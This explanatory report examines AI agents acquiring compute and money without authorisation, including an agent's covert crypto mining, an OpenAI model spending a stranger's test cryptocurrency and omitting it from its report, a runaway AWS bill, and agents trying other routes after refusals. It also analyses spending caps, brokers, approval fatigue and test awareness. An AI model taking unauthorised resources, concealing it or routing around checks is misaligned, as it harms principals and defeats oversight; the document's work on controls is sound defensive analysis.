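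An intruder may have been involved after all. In *sfv's shortform*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant suggests that the agent could have installed a malicious software package. A connection to an outside machine would have been much more useful to an attacker than to an agent already working inside Alibaba's cloud. The logs, as the team describes them, don't rule this out, because an agent that unknowingly installs malicious software also starts the actions that lead to the mining. The text of the commands could settle the question, but the team's account doesn't include it.

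The agent's motive is equally uncertain. The Block's article interprets the episode as an agent deciding that more compute and money would help it finish its tasks. The team calls the events only "instrumental side effects" of tool use during training. Mining fits the instrumental argument only if the agent could spend the coins on its task, and the team reports no way for it to do so. Training that failed to penalise useless actions could have produced the same records.

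Alibaba and the researchers did not immediately answer press questions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. In the paper, the team says its remedy was to assemble scenarios with hidden security pitfalls, generate examples of safe behaviour in them, and use those examples in later training.

An incident at OpenAI fits the instrumental argument more closely. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, reports that a model ran out of funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. The task needed the funds, so the model may not have taken more than necessary, but it had no permission to take them. ROME's mining was excessive as well as unauthorised. Evaluators who record only how much an agent took beyond what it needed would therefore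 detect ROME's mining but could miss the OpenAI model's use of the wallet.

### Do the low rates and the incident conflict?

The SysAdmin rates and the ROME incident are compatible, mainly because training involves many more attempts. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* quotes the team's description of ROME as "trained on over one million trajectories", each of which records an agent working on a task. If an agent started mining once in every 100,000 attempts, a million attempts would produce about ten incidents. A benchmark of 2,800 tasks would have about a 3 percent chance of producing even one.

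Even if a given behaviour never occurred in a benchmark of 2,800 tasks, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.1 percent, or around 1,000 incidents in a million attempts.

The settings also differed. Azarm and colleagues tested finished models, which developers had already trained to behave well, on a machine with little worth taking, while the ROME team had an unfinished model on servers full of GPUs. The ROME incident is not enough to estimate how often agents mine cryptocurrency, because teams whose agents never do so have no reason to publish that.

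*OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's account of a similar gap between testing and use. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations "had not captured". They paused access and wrote new evaluations based on what they had seen.

### Agents that know they are being tested

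A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Azarm and colleagues made their environment resemble a real deployment and searched all the transcripts for signs that a model had noticed the test. But their agents received a queue of named tasks and saw test results after each attempt, and few human administrators work that way. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic warns of such subtler forms of awareness on its Alignment Science Blog and accepts that simulated deployments "are never perfect replicas of real ones".

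If agents recognise the test in a fraction a of runs and never seek power in those runs, the rate in the other runs is the measured rate divided by 1 − a. Nobody has measured a for SysAdmin, but its measured rate of 1.43 percent would imply a rate of 2.9 percent in the other runs if a were 0.5, and 14 percent if a were 0.9.

Awareness of being tested can also raise the rate, because an agent that believes nothing around it is real may take things it would otherwise leave alone. Anthropic's models similarly attacked real systems that they thought were part of an exercise. In the OpenAI case, the money was test currency. Slashdot's *An OpenAI Research Agent 'Stole' Test Ethereum to Finish a Coding Task* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that models can act on their own estimate of the harm without the owner's permission.

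ROME's training tasks ran in sandboxes with automatic tests, so the agent had grounds for treating its surroundings as artificial. But the firewall wasn't part of any test, and the agent had no obvious reason to expect that anyone was watching its network traffic. If the agent was responsible for the incident, it is therefore better evidence than a staged one of what an agent does when it doesn't expect to be observed.

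Evaluators could measure consumption where the agent cannot see it, from the cloud provider's bill or the network, and compare results from staged tests with logs of ordinary work. Anthropic suggests that evaluators who find excess consumption look at what the model appeared to believe and which alternatives it had, since a model that made an ordinary mistake needs different safeguards from one that understood the conflict and went ahead.

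### Compute that agents may allocate as they choose

If tests cannot reliably show what an agent tends to take, knowing how much it is allowed to take matters more. In November 2026, researchers at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception and similar risks, published *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes that a US government task force set a standard for AI companies to report how much of their AI research they have delegated to agents. One proposed measure is how much compute agents can allocate to experiments without human approval.

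An agent authorised to acquire resources can take more than its task needs without breaking any rule. Pistillo and colleagues single out compute because it limits the number and size of the experiments an agent can run. An agent with misaligned goals could use a generous compute allowance for research that doesn't serve the company, such as improving its own hacking skills.

The proposal covers single agents and also groups of agents able to coordinate, which can control far more compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. If each agent could use eight GPU-hours a day without asking, together they would control 240,000 GPU-hours a day, the equivalent of 10,000 GPUs running around the clock. That would cost about $658,000 a day at the transaction price used earlier. If a company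 reported only the allowance per agent, this total would look trivial.

The measure also depends on what counts as human approval. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were covertly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. If staff approve nearly every request for compute, the agents have much more discretion in practice than the official figure indicates. A company could check for this by planting deliberately wasteful requests and counting how many its staff reject. Pistillo and colleagues recommend the same test for other decisions that companies reserve for humans.

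Outsiders would also need to check the reported numbers, but they may not get the access they need. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the most extensive independent assessment so far was meant to verify how much compute a company devoted to safety, but that check was dropped from its scope midway.

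## How do cloud spending limits work, and when do they fail?

A company that sets a compute allowance for its agents also needs a way to enforce it. Cloud providers and payment companies offer six main kinds of limit. One only sends a message, and two act on cost data that may be a day old.

| Limit | What it measures | How late its data are | What it stops | What can keep costing money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
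| Budget alert | Billed cost | Hours to a day | Nothing | Everything |
| Automatic budget action | Billed cost | Hours to a day | Whatever the customer chose beforehand | Everything else |
| Spending cap | Estimated cost, or credit used | Minutes at best | New use of the services it covers | Work in progress, storage, fixed commitments |
| Quota | Quantity held at once | No delay | Requests above the limit | Everything already running |
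| Prepaid balance | Money left | Depends on how often the seller deducts charges | Usually all paid use, at zero | Storage, at some sellers |
| Card or wallet limit | Payments | No delay, but payment may come long after use | Payments above the limit | Anything the seller bills later |

### Alerts and automatic actions

AWS updates its budgets up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that customers may overspend before an alert reaches them. It sends an alert about actual spending only once per budget period, so an operator who misses the email may not get another until the next month. Forecast alerts could come sooner, but they need about five weeks of usage data, so they won't work for an account opened for an agent last week.

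Customers can sometimes pay to shorten this delay. Snowflake's *Cost management* (2025) announced that the data company's customers could have their budgets refreshed every hour, but that this would increase the compute costs of running the budget. Microsoft generates budget emails for its pay-as-you-go office services once every 24 hours, according to Topedia's *Microsoft 365 Pay-as-you-go budget limits in the Microsoft 365 Admin Center* (2025). Alerts can also fail to arrive. ITPro's *Azure spending notifications for customers unavailable until March, Microsoft warns* describes a fault that left some resellers without notifications even when they had set budgets.

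Even a prompt alert may be useless when a job spends money quickly. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a post on Google's developer forum, a student describes setting a £5 alert, training a model for about four hours and receiving a bill for £11,550. If the cost built up evenly, the job passed £5 after about six seconds.

An automatic action works even if nobody reads the email. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* explains that a customer can have AWS apply a rule against creating new resources, or stop particular servers and databases, automatically or after a person approves. The rule doesn't stop servers that are already running, so a customer worried about a runaway agent needs both actions. A company's central account can impose the rule on another account, but it can't stop that account's servers.

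Servers stopped by a budget action may also restart. AWS's Auto Scaling service, which keeps a chosen number of servers running, restarts or replaces them unless a second action removes the permissions it uses. AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* gives a similar warning about Elastic Beanstalk, a service that runs web applications. Even if a server stays off, the customer can still be charged for its disks and reserved internet addresses.

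AWS also publishes a ready-made set of actions, which emails the customer at 80 percent of the budget and acts at 90 percent. It first covered only servers, and AWS later added some databases and machine-learning tools. On a $100 budget, an agent spending $272 an hour would use up the 10 percent margin in about two minutes.

### Spending caps at Google and Microsoft

Google opened a public preview of true spending caps in July 2026. When a customer's estimated costs for the month exceed the cap they set, Google blocks further use of the service. For AI services, this happens within minutes, according to *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026).

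Spend caps can act quickly because they use estimates at list price instead of waiting for the final bill. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that these estimates leave out discounts and credits. A customer with a 30 percent discount and a $1,000 cap would therefore lose the service after spending about $700. The customer still pays for any spending above the cap, and Google suggests setting the cap slightly below the true limit.

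Each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services are eligible: two that supply AI models and two that run customers' code on demand. Google's ordinary server rental isn't eligible, so a cap would not have stopped the agent that rented ten GPU servers in the first section's example. After a cap takes effect, requests in progress run to completion, and Google keeps charging for storage and other persistent resources. A cap might not have prevented the student's £11,550 bill, because her training job might have counted as a request in progress.

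If somebody lifts the cap, which takes one click, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount, so it won't stop an agent that keeps retrying. Google also lifts every cap at the start of the next month and resets the count to zero. An agent still retrying could then spend the full amount again.

Microsoft has had a cap for much longer, but only for customers spending credit. According to Microsoft's *Azure spending limit*, the limit always equals the credit, and customers on pay-as-you-go pricing can't turn one on. When the credit runs out, Azure disables the customer's services for the rest of the billing period and shuts down their virtual machines. Under the free account's terms, a customer who wants to continue must remove the limit, so the cap no longer applies once they start spending their own money.

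An early Microsoft blog post on the Azure trial account shows a user who exceeded the 750 free hours by more than 200 before the account shut down. Microsoft didn't charge the user for the $24.48 overrun.

### Quotas, prepaid balances and payment limits

A provider enforces a quota by checking each request before supplying anything, so the usage data it relies on are always current. If the quota is eight GPUs, the provider refuses a request for a ninth regardless of the bill. The quota doesn't guarantee the first eight, either. Microsoft's *Azure pay-as-you-go terms & conditions* states that a quota is not a commitment that enough capacity will be available.

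A quota limits how much an agent can rent at once, but not how long it can keep renting. An agent that fails to release its eight GPUs will run up the $16,000 monthly rent given earlier without exceeding its quota.

A prepaid balance, such as Hyperbolic's $25 deposit, limits total spending unless the seller extends credit. The limit is less strict if the seller deducts charges infrequently or if someone refills the account. Nebius, which rents out GPUs, advises customers who get a budget alert to top up their balance if they expected the spending and to delete the resources if they didn't. A person can judge which to do, but an agent with its own wallet may treat every low balance as a reason to top up.

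Limits on a card or wallet work best when the agent pays before it receives anything, as with the AWS payment service described earlier. But most cloud accounts bill after use. The bank can decline the charge for last week's servers, but the provider has already supplied them and the customer still owes the money.

The default spending limit in Stripe Projects is $100 a month for each provider, so an agent that bought from every provider in the catalogue could spend over $6,000 a month without exceeding any limit. Cloudflare suggests that customers who raise the limit also set budget alerts, which would notify them of the extra spending but not prevent it.

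### The overshoot formula

Let r be the highest rate at which the agent spends money, d the delay before the cost appears in the data, and a the time between that moment and the actual stop. The loss between crossing the threshold and stopping is at most

L ≤ r × (d + a)

The reaction time, a, includes the wait for someone to approve an action. If the spending data are 12 hours old and the person who must approve the stop is asleep for another eight, the agent can spend for 20 hours before anyone stops it.

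A quota of Q units at a price of p per hour changes the formula by bounding the rate itself:

r ≤ p × Q

With a quota of eight GPUs at $2.74 per GPU-hour, an agent's spending rate can't exceed $21.92 an hour, so a 24-hour billing delay can add at most about $526 in charges. Without a quota, the spending rate depends on how quickly the agent can place orders. A principal can't do much about the provider's billing delay, but can usually ask for a smaller quota.

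The price p also needs a limit, because a quota of ten servers allows either ten tiny machines or ten with eight GPUs each. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) quotes AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt, who recommends blocking expensive server types in any account an agent uses.

A server quota also doesn't limit purchases other than servers. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in one day after thieves stole its access keys. The thieves used the keys to call Claude models through Amazon's model service. At that average rate, about $583 an hour, an eight-hour delay would cost about $4,700. For model access, the equivalent of a server quota is a limit on tokens per minute.

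### The DN42 bill

In May 2026, an operator using the name JertLinc asked an agent to index DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. The agent had a deadline and full access to an AWS account. JertLinc's side of the story comes mainly from chat logs that Lan Tian, a member of the network, published in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026).

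The agent decided to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. According to InfoQ, it ordered five large servers (m8g.12xlarge) and load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. It then resubmitted the order repeatedly, creating duplicates of the whole set. JertLinc noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

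Over 24 hours, the bill averages $272 an hour. The next table applies the formula at that rate.

| Time before the stop | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Alert when a server starts, with a quick response | $68 |
| 1 hour | Budget that refreshes hourly | $272 |
| 8 hours | Shortest typical gap between AWS budget updates | $2,177 |
| 12 hours | Longest typical gap between AWS budget updates | $3,266 |
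| 24 hours | Billing data at their slowest | $6,531 |

If JertLinc had set an automatic stop at $100, the agent would have passed that limit after 22 minutes. If the stop had taken effect eight hours later, the agent would have spent almost $2,300.

Even that figure is probably too low, because the agent kept adding servers. If its spending rate had risen steadily from zero and produced the same total after 24 hours, the last eight hours would have cost about $3,600, more than half the bill. The formula still holds, but r has to be the highest rate during the delay, which is higher than the daily average.

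The five servers account for only about 4 percent of the $6,531 bill. AWS's list price for an m8g.12xlarge is about $2.15 an hour in its Northern Virginia region, so five cost roughly $259 a day. The remaining $6,270 or so must have come from the duplicates, the other services and possibly data traffic. About 126 such servers would have had to run all day to reach $6,531 on their own.

Data traffic could have added a lot to the bill. One part of Lan Tian's account is headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic". Egress is data that leaves AWS, and the customer pays for it. At AWS's usual list prices of 5 to 9 cents per gigabyte, sending 20 gigabits per second costs $450 to $810 an hour, so about nine hours would cover the whole remainder. It is far from certain that the agent ever sent data at its planned speed, and only an itemised bill could show how the cost divides. This matters for choosing a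 limit because a quota of five servers would have prevented the duplicates but would not have capped the traffic charge.

The agent did face a time limit. It told the network's administrators that its AWS key would expire the following week. At $272 an hour, running for a week would have cost about $46,000.

AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, but a principal can't count on such a reduction. Better protection was available at the time, because AWS's activity log records a new server within minutes, while the server's cost can take a day to appear. InfoQ therefore recommends alerts on the log entries, with budgets as a backup. Someone still has to be awake to respond to an alert, unless a script does it.

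### Why providers send alerts instead of stopping the service

People who defend alerts usually argue that a hard cap can break something people depend on. *Handling Azure credit limits*, an old Microsoft blog post, gives the hypothetical example of an app that becomes a huge success and is shut down because its new users push it to its spending limit.

Google's older and even blunter method of stopping costs requires the customer to build a small program that disconnects a project from its billing account when a budget notice arrives. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* warns that this terminates every service in the project, including free ones, and doesn't guarantee that spending stays within the budget. If a firm runs its online shop and its agent in the same project, overspending by the agent would take the shop offline.

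Automatic stops also depend on accurate billing data. For about a day and a half in July 2026, AWS showed customers false cost estimates, some in the quadrillions of dollars. The Stack (2026) reports that the error set off budget alerts around the world. A customer whose budget was set to stop servers automatically could have lost a working service because of a false estimate.

The providers' defence is weaker than they make it sound, since they also earn money from the overshoot. InfoQ quotes Magnus Eriksson, a former AWS employee, who argues that a company truly devoted to its customers would make billing at least "semi realtime". Google's new caps suggest this is feasible for some services. Google also reduced the damage a cap can do by applying it to only one service and deleting nothing.

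Whether a hard stop is worthwhile depends on what else it would interrupt. Let q be the chance that a breach of the limit comes from a runaway agent and not from genuine demand, S the money a stop would save in the first case, and D the damage it would do in the second. A hard stop is the better choice when

q × S > (1 − q) × D

If S is $6,000 and an interruption costs $1,000, a hard stop saves money on average when more than one in seven breaches is a runaway. For a shop that would lose $50,000 from an interruption, nearly nine in ten breaches would have to be runaways.

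Most agents doing research, testing or one-off jobs are close to the first case, because nobody outside the company notices if they stop until morning. The DN42 scan, for example, had no users. An agent like this should have its own account with a hard limit, separate from the accounts that serve customers, and the shop can keep its alerts.

### Testing a limit before relying on it

A spending limit can look correct on a settings page and still fail. The simplest test is to spend past it on purpose. Takei (武井, 2026), in *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ*, did this with Google's new caps, setting each to 100 yen (less than a dollar). A script repeatedly requested images from an AI model. Google refused the fortieth request, about twelve minutes after the first, judging by the pace of requests in the log.

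The warning emails for 50 and 80 percent never arrived, probably because the script spent the money too quickly. They did arrive in a slower test on a service that runs customers' code. When the model service refused a request, its error message identified the breached spending cap, but the other service returned an error about a program that had failed to start. An agent that received the second message might reasonably try to repair its program and submit it again.

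Takei's caps also worked on an account bought through a reseller, although Google's documentation excludes such accounts. Caps could also fail on accounts that the documentation includes, which is a reason to test the exact account the agent will use.

To measure how long a spending limit takes to stop a server, an evaluator needs a steady, known spending rate. Suppose a test server costs $1 an hour and the limit is $5. The true cost reaches the limit after five hours, and the evaluator records when the alert arrives and when the server stops. Even with a 24-hour delay, the test costs only $29. The evaluator should then wait for the final bill, which will show any disks, addresses or replacement servers that kept adding charges after the server stopped.

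One run isn't enough to measure the delay if the provider updates its data at intervals. A run that crosses the limit just before an update will have a short delay, but the next run could have a delay of 12 hours. If runs start at random times, each has a 25 percent chance of crossing the limit in the first quarter of the interval, when the delay is longest. The chance of at least one such delay is 76 percent with five runs and 94 percent with ten.

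An evaluator can test whether a spending limit covers unsettled orders by setting a $100 cap and sending ten $60 orders at the same moment. Exactly one should succeed. If the seller checks each order against the full $100, it may accept all ten, for a total of $600. A seller can avoid this by reserving the money when it accepts each order.

The evaluator should also repeat the test across every region and account the agent can reach. A quota of eight GPUs that applies separately in ten regions allows 80 GPUs in total, which raises the maximum spending rate from $22 to $219 an hour. Google's caps each cover a single project, so an agent with permission to create new projects could spend outside them.

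Usage covered by free allowances may not count toward a limit based on cost. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* explains that an ordinary budget subtracts credits by default and can show a negative balance. An agent with $300 of credit could use all of it before the budget registered any spending. Google's caps don't subtract credits, so they could stop the same agent while its bill was still zero. A principal who cares about how much compute an agent uses, not just the bill, should test with credits switched on and check the usage log.

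The program that disables billing needs its own test. Google's Python sample code starts in a simulation mode, which logs a message that billing has been disabled but leaves everything running. A customer who forgets to change that setting has no protection, although the log suggests otherwise. The program also needs permission to disable billing, and it may run on one of the services that Google's caps can pause. If a cap pauses that service first, the program can't run, and the project's servers will keep incurring charges.

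## How can a principal control what an acquired resource is allowed to do?

A spending limit caps what an agent pays for a server, but the access rights that come with the server determine what the agent can do with it, and these may not appear in the order or on the bill. Zhu and Wang's earlier examples, the $20 server with an administrator's credential and the four free workers, would both have stayed within a $20 limit.

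In a third example, an agent buys a $20 service and receives a credential for it. The seller refunds the $20 but doesn't cancel the credential. The refund restores the agent's budget, so it can make a second purchase. It then holds two working credentials when its principal meant it to have one, although the accounts show a net spend of $20.

To catch these cases, somebody has to check what each resource can do and count what the agent still holds. A budget does neither.

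### Controls that cloud platforms already have

Programs on a cloud server usually act under an identity that the customer attaches to the server. AWS calls this a role and Google calls it a service account. The identity determines which files, databases and other services the programs can reach, so both companies generally treat permission to attach one as separate from permission to start a server.

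AWS gives the example of Alice, a user who has no access to her company's file storage. If she could attach a role with storage access to a service, she could use that service to work on the files. An agent in Alice's position could rent a cheap server, attach such a role to it, and gain access that its principal had withheld. Administrators can prevent this by listing the roles that a user may attach. AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* warns that using a wildcard instead of a list lets the user attach any role. Attaching a role leaves no log entry of its own, so an investigator has to look for it in the record of the server's creation.

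Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company. Somebody asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, but it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check blocked the attempt. A list of approved roles would also have blocked it, as long as the administrator role wasn't on the list.

An agent can also receive broad rights without choosing them. Unless customers specify otherwise, Google Cloud attaches a default service account to servers they create through its website or command-line program. In some organisations this account automatically holds the Editor role, which gives it wide powers over the project. Google turned the automatic grant off by default for organisations created after 3 May 2024. Google also says that several of its older cloud services once let users attach identities without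 the usual permission, and that they still do in some organisations.

A company with several AWS accounts can set rules for all of them. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that these rules limit what users can do but never grant access. An action goes ahead only if both the rules and the user's own permissions allow it. The limit applies even to an account's administrator, so it would still restrict a server acquired with administrator rights. The organisation's management account is a bad place to run an agent because the limit doesn't apply there.

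An expiry time limits how long a mistake can last. According to Google Cloud's *Limit the run time of a VM*, customers can set a server to be stopped or deleted automatically, either after a set running time or on a set date. Google Cloud's *Limit the run time of VMs in a MIG* describes how the limit applies separately to each server in a group built from one template. With a seven-day running time, a server that joins the group on day five could run until day twelve, so a fixed end date is safer for a task with a deadline. Neither limit closes an account that the agent has opened elsewhere.

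The remaining control is human approval. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes a spend request, in which an agent asks to pay a specific amount to a specific seller. If the customer approves, Stripe's Link wallet issues a single-use payment credential. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* also describes an option where the customer approves a whole budget, which the agent can then spend without asking again. A company could combine the two by letting an agent spend freely up to $50 and requiring approval above that. The agent would still be able to acquire both the $20 server and the four free workers without approval.

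### Zhu and Wang's six stages

Zhu and Wang propose an additional check between delivery and use. A broker, which is a program outside the agent's control, places every order and receives whatever the provider delivers. The agent gets only a handle, a reference that works through the broker and nowhere else. The principal's limits, which Zhu and Wang call an envelope, can cover identities, data and numbers of resources. An order goes through six stages:

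1. Propose: the agent asks for a resource. The broker checks that the principal's grant is still valid and covers this provider, type of product and purpose. It records the request under a permanent key.
2. Reserve: the broker obtains evidence that the money or quota for the order is available and set aside.
3. Dispatch: the broker checks that the grant hasn't expired or changed, saves the order and sends it. A retry uses the same key, so a lost reply shouldn't lead to a second purchase.
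4. Quarantine: the broker matches the delivery to the order and locks it away from the agent.
5. Resolve: the broker asks the provider what the resource can actually do, including which identity it has, which networks and data it can reach, and whether it can create further resources. If an answer is missing, the broker assumes the widest rights the resource could have. If it can't establish even that, the resource stays locked.
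6. Activate: the broker adds the resource to everything already active under the same principal's authority and checks the total against the envelope. If the total passes, the agent gets its handle.

The broker also checks each later use of a resource, because the resource's rights can change after purchase. On Google Cloud, for example, adding a role to a service account widens the access of every server that uses that account.

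The $20 server would fail at activation, after the broker found the administrator rights. One of the four free workers would become active and the other three would stay locked. The refunded credential would keep counting against the limit until the provider confirmed that it no longer worked.

Checking the total also lets a principal set rules about combinations. For example, the principal might let an agent hold a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing to the internet, but not both.

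Activation controls whether a server can be used but has little effect on its cost. A provider may start charging as soon as the server exists, and an eight-GPU machine locked for eight hours would cost about $175 at the transaction price used earlier. Zhu and Wang allow for creating the server in a disabled state, but if a provider doesn't offer this, the principal still needs a spending cap.

### Why the transaction record isn't enough

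Zhu and Wang prove that a monitor cannot reliably decide whether to activate a resource from the transaction record alone, which holds details such as the order, price, payment approval and receipt. Suppose two deliveries have the same record z, but one server is read-only and the other has administrator rights. The monitor's decision f(z) depends only on z, so it must be the same for both. Accepting lets in the dangerous server, while refusing or returning "unsure" blocks the harmless one.

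The proof rules out a monitor that accepts every acceptable delivery and no others, though a monitor that refuses everything would still be safe. Providers could get around this result by guaranteeing an upper limit on what a product can do. For example, if a certain type of server could never have an identity attached, a receipt naming that type would be enough to show that the server has none.

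Two companies could place the same order with Google at the same price and have identical records, but one could receive a server with Editor rights because its administrators never changed a setting for the default service account.

### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested their design on 60 constructed traces, or step-by-step records of an acquisition. They covered five kinds of resource: paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and new agents. The software accepted all 20 benign traces and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It rejected 25 at activation, five during delivery and ten only when the agent tried to use the resource, which is a good reason to keep checking after activation.

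Six simpler monitors, including one that checked only the amount spent, accepted all 60 traces. Zhu and Wang built the traces to produce this result, so it illustrates their proof but doesn't measure how often real budget monitors fail.

The 18-case test used real containers, which are isolated environments for running software, on a local computer. Requests came through components of two existing coding agents, nine cases through OpenAI's Codex and nine through Google's Gemini CLI.

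| Cases | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2 | Container started and finished |
| Faulty or unregistered request | 6 | Rejected before a container existed |
| Missing or outdated permit, or changed settings | 8 | Container created but never started |
| Reuse of a single-use permit | 2 | First start allowed, second refused |

None of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised start. But no AI model chose the requests, and no cloud company took part.

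These tests are good evidence that the software follows its own rules. A separately written checker agreed with it on all 60 traces and detected all 89 records that the researchers deliberately altered. But the tests don't reliably show how the software would handle real purchases, because the same people designed the defence and the attacks. Even if the traces were a random sample, software that made no errors on them could still miss up to 7 percent of unsafe acquisitions and refuse up to 14 percent of good ones.

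### The assumptions

The safety proofs rest on eleven assumptions:

| Subject | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Every order, delivery, activation and use goes through the broker |
| Evidence | Nobody can forge grants, receipts or the provider's data |
| Unknown rights | The broker assumes a safe upper limit or refuses |
| Identity | The broker can tell when several accounts belong to one party |
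| Rules | The software applies the principal's limits correctly |
| Storage | The database saves each change completely or not at all |
| Providers | The provider confirms the order's key and can report how the order ended |
| Freshness | The broker can read the current version of every permission |
| Accounting | The evidence about money and quotas is reliable |
| Use | The final check and the action happen as a single step |
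| Decidability | Every check finishes with an answer |

Coverage matters most, because the broker can't inspect a purchase that bypasses it. Zhu and Wang exclude general command-line access and direct network connections from their claim, although many coding agents have both. A company can close much of this gap within one cloud account by allowing only the broker to create servers and attach identities, but that doesn't help with sellers outside the account. An agent with its own wallet could use x402 to pay a seller that requires no account, so the broker would have to control the wallet too. The company would also have to restrict the agent's internet access to prevent free sign-ups.

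The broker can stop the extra free workers only if it can tell that all four aliases belong to the same party, which is also a strong assumption.

Evidence from providers may be unreliable or missing. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 reachable MCP servers, about 41 percent of which offered tools without authentication. Zhu and Wang checked 32 public sources, mostly specifications for payments and agent communication, for the 39 pieces of information that activation needs. Of the 1,248 pairings of a source with a piece of information, 1,230 were unavailable from the source.

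A broker that meets every assumption can still approve an unnecessary purchase. In Wei and Xiong's example, an agent could write a report from local records or send the same records to an outside analysis service. If the principal's limits allow the outside service, the broker can approve its use, even though the local plan would have disclosed nothing.

### The burden on useful work

The checks are fast. In Zhu and Wang's benchmark, a complete trace took a median of 2 milliseconds, excluding storage, networks and the provider's work. Waiting for a provider could take much longer. If an order times out and the provider can't confirm whether it succeeded, the resource stays locked and the job waits.

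Refusals are probably a larger problem. The broker refuses whatever it can't assess, and public specifications omit most of the information it needs, so it could buy from few sellers until somebody wrote an adapter for each. A refusal may also lead the agent to look for another route. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described an agent that tried a different approach after several refusals. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the intended limit. Refusals therefore make incomplete coverage more dangerous, because the agent's next route may bypass the broker.

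Asking a person to approve each purchase is a weak safeguard. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers rejected only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have blocked just under 90 percent.

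Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The decline over a session is still a bad sign for an agent that asks about dozens of small purchases. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, describes a general trade-off in which removing prompts reduces fatigue but lets more actions through unexamined. The classifier avoids some of that trade-off, but it misses 11 percent of dangerous commands, which is too many for it to be the only protection against misuse of administrator rights.

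Even without fatigue, an approver may lack the information needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action itself. Someone who approves "one cloud server, $20" sees the same record as the monitor in Zhu and Wang's proof, so they can't distinguish the two servers either. Approval would be more useful after the resolve stage, when the prompt could list the server's actual rights.

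A firm prohibition blocks an action without asking the user to approve it. In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for an agent, but 148 overreaching actions still went ahead, including 133 that users approved when the agent asked. A rule of "never" would have blocked all the overreach involving private data without blocking anything the tasks required.

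For acquired resources, a company could ban administrator rights, let the broker activate small read-only machines by itself, and ask a person to review only the cases in between. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show how easily an action can be undone. By that standard, a server the company can delete within the hour needs less scrutiny than a one-year contract, even if the first payment is the same.

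## Can cloud providers recognise and cut off an agent that is acting without permission?

A cloud provider can easily cut off a customer, but it often can't tell which customers to cut off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how compute providers could help to regulate AI, rates suspending an account as highly feasible because the provider controls the hardware. But permission depends on what the principal told the agent, which the provider rarely knows. In the earlier example of ten servers rented on a valid account, the provider would see the same order from a paying customer whether or not anybody had asked for the servers.

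### What a provider can see

The next table lists the records providers can hold and how easily a customer could falsify them, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*. The middle column applies this to agents.

| Record | What it might reveal about an agent | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment card, IP address, login times, device | A stolen or invented identity | Yes, much of it |
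| Hardware ordered and hours used | A sudden burst of buying | Hardly at all |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | The kind of work | Partly, by slowing the work down |
| Processor and memory activity | The kind of work, in more detail | Partly, by slowing the work down |
| Code, data and models | What the work actually is | The provider normally can't inspect it |

Purchase records are probably the most useful data for detecting a runaway agent. The small agency whose stolen keys cost it $14,000 in a day normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, so even a simple rule would have flagged the change. But a company's spending can jump just as sharply after it launches a popular product, so a sudden burst of buying is a better reason to phone the customer than to suspend the account.

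Login patterns are less informative, because an agent normally uses its principal's credentials. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, drew on 14 expert interviews to study how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They rate round-the-clock activity as a weak sign because an agent can easily imitate human hours. Plenty of ordinary software also runs all night. One engineer thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, and recommended watching for harmful behaviour from either. Another, who had worked on security detection, described years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". Lists of known threat patterns had worked better, but there are still few documented cases of rogue agents to build such a list from.

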